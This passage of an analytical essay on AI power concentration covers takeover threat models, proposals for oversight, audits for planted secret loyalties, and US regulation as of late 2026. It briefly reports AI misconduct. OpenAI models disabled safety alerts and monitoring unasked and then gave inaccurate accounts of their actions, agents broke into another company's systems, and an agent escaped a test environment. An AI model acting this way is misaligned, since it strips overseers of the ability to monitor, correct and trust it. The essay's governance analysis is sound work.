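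Several commenters replied that people who favour pivotal acts have mostly given up on convincing governments, and that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. Events in 2026 gave Critch some support, since Claude Mythos got the attention of officials in Washington and Brussels within weeks. But the American government responded mainly by cutting off foreigners' access to Anthropic's new models, which is very different from the cooperation Critch had in mind.

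In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed reaching a similar result through many institutions. Several states and companies might each build part of an "AI immune system" that secures the internet and disables computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control the drones used against them. He said he talks about burning GPUs because it sounds frightening, whereas vague proposals can hide equally frightening powers.

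He is right that any system able to stop every dangerous project needs enormous power. Critch's version still has an important advantage, because many institutions would have to cooperate before anyone could use that power, and some could refuse. If a single company had that power and misjudged the danger, nobody could stop it.

### How long good intentions last

A leader who takes control in an emergency may sincerely promise to give it back. But once nobody else has comparable AI, nobody can enforce the promise, and the leader can always find another danger to justify waiting. AI developers have already broken smaller promises under much weaker temptation. A leader with exclusive control would also attract rivals, since anyone who replaced them would gain all of that control at once. Fear of those rivals would give the leader another reason to keep it.

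Even a leader who never changes will eventually need a successor. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 2% chance that a bad leader replaces a good one, and that bad leaders never give up power. After 35 years, a bad leader is slightly more likely than not to be in charge. Democracies also elect bad leaders, but they can usually remove them. A good leader could avoid this problem by telling the AI to follow their wishes forever, but that would make their mistakes permanent too.

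The people in front could mean well and still make large mistakes. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to provide glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky thought the people of 1800 would be horrified by much of modern life, including some of the changes we are proudest of. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights for an AI to protect forever, he would get at least three wrong. When power is spread among many groups, others can reject one group's errors and show that something else works better.

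We should also expect the people who take sole control to be worse, on average, than the people who could have taken it. Suppose that 5% of potential leaders are ruthless, and that a ruthless leader given the chance would seize sole control 80% of the time, while a decent one would 5% of the time. Then about 46% of those who seized it would be ruthless.

### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

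Tom Davidson relies on this kind of selection in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), where he leans towards thinking that a world ruled by one human, or a small group, would be worse than one ruled by AI. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI for being kind and honest, and can watch its behaviour far more closely than parents or police can watch people's. The humans most likely to seize power are also unusually likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some would want revenge or enjoy hurting people, which AI with strange goals probably wouldn't.

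He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely to make enormous, stupid mistakes, for example in handling threats. A ruler with AI advisers could avoid many of these mistakes, but only if they listened to the advice.

Davidson gives several reasons to doubt his conclusion. An AI takeover would show that the AI's training had gone badly wrong. We also know roughly what humans value, including friendship, games and love, while an AI's values could be almost anything. Future AI may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward it for getting things done, with only a little training in kindness. Such an AI might use the future for something with hardly any value to us. A human dictator might behave better once secure, with nothing left to gain by mistreating people.

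Whether a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover depends mostly on whether AI that seized power would still care about things humans recognise as good. Davidson thinks it probably would, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's researchers expect it to kill everyone. Davidson's description of present-day AI as "really nice and ethical" now looks too generous, because he wrote it before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026. Still, his argument about which humans seize power holds even if AI would be worse. People who want to prevent an AI takeover can't assume that any human in charge would be acceptable.

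### What is lost when few people's values count

In its work on moral diversity, Forethought considers how many people should share power if the aim is to make the distant future as good as possible. In one of its models, people eventually divide up the resources of space. Most care only about nearby resources, so the distant galaxies go to the few who want them. Some of those few, the idealists, would use the galaxies for whatever is truly most valuable, and the rest would use them for something else. In this model, the future is better when there are more idealists relative to the rest.

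The results below are for randomly chosen groups, assuming one person in 10,000 is an idealist and one in 10,000 is a rival who wants the same resources for something else.

| People sharing power | Average share of the best possible future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

A small group does badly because it probably contains no idealists. A real group that had seized power would probably do worse than the table suggests, because its members would be more alike than people chosen at random.

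Larger groups have other advantages. Suppose each person in power gets a thousandth as much satisfaction from a dollar anyone spends on a shared project as from a dollar spent on a project of their own. If 2,000 of them agree to give a dollar each to the shared project, each gets two dollars' worth of satisfaction for one dollar. In a group of 500, each would get only fifty cents' worth, so they would have no reason to make the deal. People who share power can also argue with one another, whereas a lone ruler may hear only flattery, from people and from AI.

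But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who would destroy everything, or threaten to. In Forethought's models, which account for this risk, the best number is roughly 10,000 to a million people, though the real optimum is probably higher because the models leave some things out. All of this depends on guesses about how common idealists and destroyers are. A single ruler who told AI to explore every moral view seriously might also find much of what a small group would miss according to the table.

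Moral diversity is a reason to involve many people, but not everyone. In the model, a random 100,000 people would do as well as all eight billion, and even a million is only about 0.01% of humanity. The argument for giving everyone else a say has to rest on fairness, and on the fact that people outside the group are usually the first to notice when its decisions hurt them.

### If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned

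Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a similar argument about AI systems that act independently of human control. Their "polarity problem" is the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and they can speak up for us and form coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several systems would be safer.

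Their conclusion depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. The next table shows the chance of having enough, assuming each system's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Surviving systems | If one aligned system is enough | If a fifth must be aligned | If a majority must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.01% |
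| 100 | Almost 100% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

With a hundred systems, we can be confident that some are aligned, but equally confident that most aren't. That is excellent if one aligned system can protect humanity, but if protection requires a fifth of them to be aligned, a hundred systems are far worse than a single winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that humanity would need a "critical mass" of aligned systems, but they don't say how large. In late 2026 there are only about three leading developers, so the rows for one and three systems are more realistic than the row for a hundred.

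The table also changes if the systems fail for the same reasons. Developers use similar methods, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same data. If a flaw in those methods would make every system misaligned, and avoiding it would make every system aligned, every figure in the table becomes 10%. A hundred systems would carry the same risk as one. A million copies of one model are close to this extreme, since they all have the same goals.

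### The case for a single controller

Well-meaning people should have better odds than 10%, so suppose each potential leader has an 80% chance of being decent. If a majority of decent leaders can restrain the rest, humanity is safe 94% of the time with five leaders and 80% of the time with one. But if any one leader can ruin everything, for instance by releasing an engineered virus, all five have to be decent, which has only a 33% chance. Whether spreading power is safer therefore depends on whether good people can stop bad ones before they do irreversible harm. They may not be able to if the weapons are much easier to use than to defend against.

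War is another danger of divided power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humans could become civilian casualties in a long conflict between AI systems, and that if such conflict were likely enough, gambling on one system might be safer. With ten systems that each have a 10% chance of being aligned, humanity starts with a 65% chance of safety if one aligned system is enough. If there were also a 2% chance each year of a war that killed everyone, humanity's chance of safety would fall to 10%, the same as with a single system, after about 93 years. Rivals could make peace well before then, but safety under a single controller would not depend on their doing so.

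A single controller also has no race to win, which is a considerable advantage if Yudkowsky is right about how hard alignment is.

These arguments support having only one body that can start a war or build the most dangerous AI, but they don't require a few people to run it. Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic, which would prevent the same wars as a dictatorship while still letting voters remove its leaders. People would have to build such a republic before the jump, though, or persuade the winner to create it afterwards. Otherwise, the single controller would be whoever happened to be in front.

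## What could keep influence spread out through a sudden jump?

Few proposals for keeping influence spread out would work if AI capability jumped within months and the leading company resisted. Most depend on the company keeping a promise, or on a court or regulator moving faster than the company does. The best prospects are arrangements that exist before the jump and that the company can't quietly drop. For example, inspectors with the power to stop the company might already work inside it, or other institutions might hold copies of its best models. As of December 2026, no American law requires either.

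### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The first is an international agency that would enforce safety standards, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The second, the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis, would merge the leading developers or pool their research, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. In the third, which Altman named the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company builds AI that can improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs".

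Altman prefers the agency, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which quotes him on the single winner: "Obviously I think that one's terrible." 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* reports that Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which plan to promote. Some employees took the "Eliezer" label as a dig at Anthropic because Yudkowsky has ties to people there. Yudkowsky has said he doesn't advocate burning GPUs.

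An international agency could probably detect a jump, but it might not be able to stop one. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments knew roughly what was happening and had nearly four years to prevent it. In an intelligence explosion, they might have a few months, and they might have to confront the United States.

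An AI agency would therefore need the power to shut down data centres, and need it before anyone had pulled ahead. In OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two colleagues suggested that such a body should be able to inspect systems, require audits and track computing power and energy use. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes tracking easier. The post also said that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI, but admitted that the company didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

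Because a merged project would have no comparable rival, nobody outside it could force it to share influence, so its own rules would have to require sharing.

Altman also told employees that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. He had complained earlier that the industry had produced too few workable ways to limit the speed of progress, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). If an intelligence explosion began within the year Altman allowed for choosing a preferred plan, OpenAI might not have chosen one yet.

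### Access to the leader's best models

Cotra proposes a law that would make AI companies sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. The leading company would then have no secret model. Rivals could use its AI in their own research, governments could check what it can do, and defenders could use it to find security flaws in their software.

A company needs some time to test a model before selling it, so the law would have to allow a delay, and much would depend on its length. At the 25-fold pace in *AI 2027*, a thirty-day delay would allow as much progress as about two years at the old rate. By the time customers got a model, the leader might already have used it to build a much better one.

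The leader could also sell very little access. Suppose it has enough chips to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers and sells access to a million of them. Its customers would have the same model, but the leader would still have 19 times as many AI workers as all of them combined. A useful law would probably have to reserve a share of the company's computing power for customers and stop it from charging prices that only a few can pay.

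Some models are also too dangerous to sell to everyone. *AI-enabled coups* deals with this by recommending different kinds of sharing for different abilities:

- Several government bodies should oversee military AI, but few people should be able to use it.
- Cyber abilities should go first to people who protect critical systems, with several parties watching how they use them.
- Employees and auditors should have the company's best AI for AI research, so that nobody can use it to create secret loyalties the others can't detect.
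- AI that is very good at strategy should usually be public. If that is too risky, board members, auditors, all the political parties and foreign governments should still have it.

Sharing dangerous abilities makes terrorists or foreign spies more likely to get them, but *AI-enabled coups* argues that it is worse for one person or group to have them alone. Sharing among branches of government also matters, because a president whose staff use superhuman AI could overwhelm a legislature that doesn't have it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools that help the branches check one another, and give citizens' groups timely access to AI that can detect and contest unlawful uses.

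If the leader resists, the kind of access the others have matters a great deal. The company can cut off a legislature that uses its AI through an online account, but not one that runs its own copy of the model on its own computers. That copy would soon be out of date if the leader kept improving its AI, but it might stay useful long enough for legislators to understand what was happening and order the company to stop.

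### AI that refuses to help its own developer

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train it to do anything else. A coup needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI replaces them, AI trained to obey the law might refuse too.

Anthropic already asks its Claude models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In the constitution it published for them in January 2026, it asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have historically needed. When it isn't clear whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is meant to consider whether the people involved are following a fair process and acting openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press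 can still hold them to account.

Training of this kind provides a fast safeguard, because the AI can refuse immediately without waiting for a court. It might even last through an intelligence explosion, if each model helped train the next and refused to make it disloyal. The safeguard is weaker if the developer's leaders resist it, since Anthropic wrote the constitution and can rewrite it. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, but Anthropic also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A chief executive who wanted to seize power would use a model without these rules, or remove them by retraining, which researchers inside AI companies do all the time.

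Companies can't yet promise that their AI will refuse to join a coup, because today's models don't follow instructions reliably enough. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI disclosed that in October two of its models, while helping to repair its systems, wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring without being asked, then gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done.

There are also many legal ways to concentrate power. In Cotra's own scenario, governments come to depend on one company through a series of purchases, all of which could be legal. A president with a loyal majority can change the law, and emergency powers can make unusual orders lawful.

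*AI-enabled coups* considers stricter rules for weapons. One would bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. Others would give each junior officer command of a small group of the weapons, or require several people to approve any order to a large group. If each of three officers independently had a 10% chance of going along with a coup, all three would agree only 0.1% of the time. But this protection disappears if the leader chooses the officers for their loyalty.

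### Checking for secret loyalties

A published constitution doesn't prove that a model follows it, since someone could still have planted a secret loyalty in the model. *AI-enabled coups* calls for independent auditors to look for hidden objectives. Ideally, they would see the inside of the model, its training data, the code that produced both and the history of changes to that code. A planted loyalty is much easier to spot in the training process than in a finished model.

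Companies can also make it harder to plant secret loyalties in a model. The biggest threat comes from senior executives, who can demand access that others don't have. Different teams can control different stages of development, and several people can review every piece of code. Once training ends, the company can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model and store it in several places. If anyone alters the model later, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies. The company can also ask a "red team", which plays the attackers, to try to plant a secret loyalty and see whether anyone notices.

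These checks could slow the company down, so a leader in a race would be tempted to skip them. They also get harder as the capability gap widens, because outside auditors have only weaker AI to help them. Giving auditors the last model they approved, to use in examining its successor, would partly solve this. But suppose an audit takes two months and the company builds a new model every two weeks. By the time the auditors report on one model, the company has built four more, so the audit protects people only if the company has to wait for the result.

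### Sharing the money

Some proposals spread the income from AI instead of access to it. The best known is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its profits if they ever reach an extraordinary size, such as 1% of world output, which is now about $1.1 trillion a year. A company that earned $3.1 trillion and owed half of everything above that threshold would pay $1 trillion, or about $120 for every person on Earth.

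A sudden jump would expose two weaknesses. A leader that used its AI mainly for its own research and spent all its income on chips might report no profit in the months when its influence was growing fastest. Once it was powerful enough to ignore a court, nobody could make it pay. Even if it did pay, receiving $120 wouldn't give anyone a say in what the AI does.

Anthropic has promised shares, which don't depend on profits. On 18 October 2026 it committed 5% of its stock to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic gave AI's effects on jobs as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches". It said this commitment and earlier pledges, including the founders' promise to give away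 80% of their wealth, would together direct roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

Anthropic's plan for a 5% share fund still needed stockholders' approval when it was announced, and the company hadn't said who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The board could add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions and bring the fund to 15%.

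This is a much larger commitment than most companies make, and it could prevent a lot of poverty if AI became extremely valuable. But the fund is part of Anthropic, so it won't give the public a separate source of power unless independent people run it. It would also need voting rights, and even Amazon's and Google's large stakes in Anthropic don't give them votes on general matters.

### Agreements made before anyone wins

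*AI-enabled coups* suggests that countries could share decisions about AI through something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that agreement, Britain and the United States promised not to use an atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. A year later Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. In 1948 Britain gave up its veto. The United States needed British scientists much less after the war than it had during it.

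The basic problem with agreeing in advance to share power is that the weaker side has the most to offer when nobody is far ahead, but the stronger side has the most reason to break the agreement once it pulls far ahead. An agreement is more likely to last if it gives the weaker side something it can keep, such as its own copy of the AI or staff in the control room who can shut the AI down.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it will ultimately obey, and that the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion then gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board becomes something like a world government, and it would be up to the board whether to hand power back.

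Forethought argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for several democratic governments to run the first AGI project together. If one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They would run the project under a temporary agreement and renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Renegotiating would let them adopt a better system, which people may be able to design once they have AGI to help them.

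Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, based loosely on its size. Giving every country one vote would give each person in a small country far more power than each American, which the United States would never accept. Giving every person one vote would let a country gain votes by creating digital citizens. A country with 50 million of a coalition's 500 million people would start with 10% of the votes, but if it then created a billion digital citizens, it would have 70%.

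The proposal leaves out most of humanity. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept a global democracy, and worries that one might choose authoritarian rule. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters brings most of the gain in moral diversity, and that going on to eight billion adds relatively little. That may be right, but people in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia would still have no vote. Forethought would give countries outside the project large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. But a project able to dominate the world could easily go back on those reassurances, just as the United States easily dropped Britain.

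A joint project between several countries would have a better chance than a national one of keeping influence spread out through a jump, because its members might control important parts of the chip supply chain and could refuse to supply the project. But if a software-driven intelligence explosion took six months, the project could finish it with the chips it already had, so members would need joint control of the running AI system as well as the chip factories.

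*AI-enabled coups* advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If they create one, it recommends that several organisations sell access to the project's AI, that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that nobody inside it can make major decisions alone. Where companies stay independent, contracts could give a company and its government each a veto over the other's most dangerous projects. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government may treat a company that refuses its demands, but Anthropic survived, and the Pentagon had to use another supplier.

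### Limits that every developer accepts

Developers could also agree not to build AI beyond a certain level of capability until they have shown that doing so is safe. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

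Such limits could spread influence as well as reduce danger, which few safety measures do. If the leader is three months ahead but has to wait six months at a limit while it gathers evidence of safety, its rivals reach the limit before it can move on, and its lead disappears. The effect would be greatest during an intelligence explosion, when a three-month lead gives the largest advantage.

The proposal is still very incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, and what would happen to those that didn't. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But developers can make a model much better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so the leading developer could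 stay within the limit and still pull far ahead.

OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. That suggests a leading developer can stop for a while. But stopping is easier after an obvious accident than when everything is working and the company is about to win.

### Seeing the jump from outside

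People can respond to a jump only if they know about it, so Chan and colleagues want governments to require standardized reports from the leading companies on how far they have automated their own research. The reports could cover the share of research that AI does, how quickly efficiency is improving, and how the company divides its budget between human researchers, experiments and AI researchers. They could also cover incidents and how the company decides to give its internal AI more to do.

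Reports are useful only if they are accurate and arrive in time. Chan and colleagues go further and suggest that independent evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, or that supervisors work inside the company. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and federal examiners supervise banks in a similar way. A supervisor who sees the work every day could notice a jump within days. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, so some senior people at both companies accept that governments should consider these measures.

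Governments would also need a way to stop the leader. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and working out in advance with data-centre operators how to pause particular research. This could work because many developers run their AI in data centres owned by other companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. But the operators aren't neutral, since Google has its own AI, and both Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic. A government could also abuse these powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

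Chan and colleagues stress that governments must prepare all this in advance. A law could set a trigger, such as a threefold speed-up in AI progress at one company, after which stricter rules would apply without a new vote. The burden of proof would also matter. A company that may continue until a regulator wins in court benefits from delay, while one that must stop until it has shown the regulator that continuing is safe has a reason to cooperate, because delay hurts it. Of all these proposals, requiring the company to stop until it has shown this, with supervisors already inside the company, seems the most likely to work against a leader that resists.

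### What binds developers in December 2026

The rules now in force are far weaker than this. The White House accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September is voluntary. The six companies that have agreed to its first deadlines are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress.

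| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Public safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours |
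| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | A similar regulator, plus government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A similar regulator, plus government evaluators inside companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

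California's law partly covers internal deployment. Large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including California's and New York's, either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify what the companies should measure. Outside auditors under the accord or the Illinois law might learn more, depending on what the companies let them see.

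These laws deal mainly with accidents and misuse, and none is designed to prevent the concentration of power. Their penalties are also small compared with what a leader could gain. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

The companies' own proposals have the same gap. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model, according to 龙. Since the bill covers use as well as release, it could apply to a model that never leaves the company. But the department could act only if the AI might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and a company could quietly gain control over a government without causing either kind of harm. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are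 also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would support independent evaluators inside each company, but they haven't agreed whether the authority should run tests itself. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027.

The MONITOR Act, proposed in Congress, would require approval for model releases, but that would do little about a leader that kept its best model to itself. Of the proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Chan and colleagues recommend. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit the pace of progress, which could keep a small lead from becoming a large capability gap. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If a company fully automated its research on the day the bill became law, its AI would be improving about ten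 times as fast by then in Chan and colleagues' main example.
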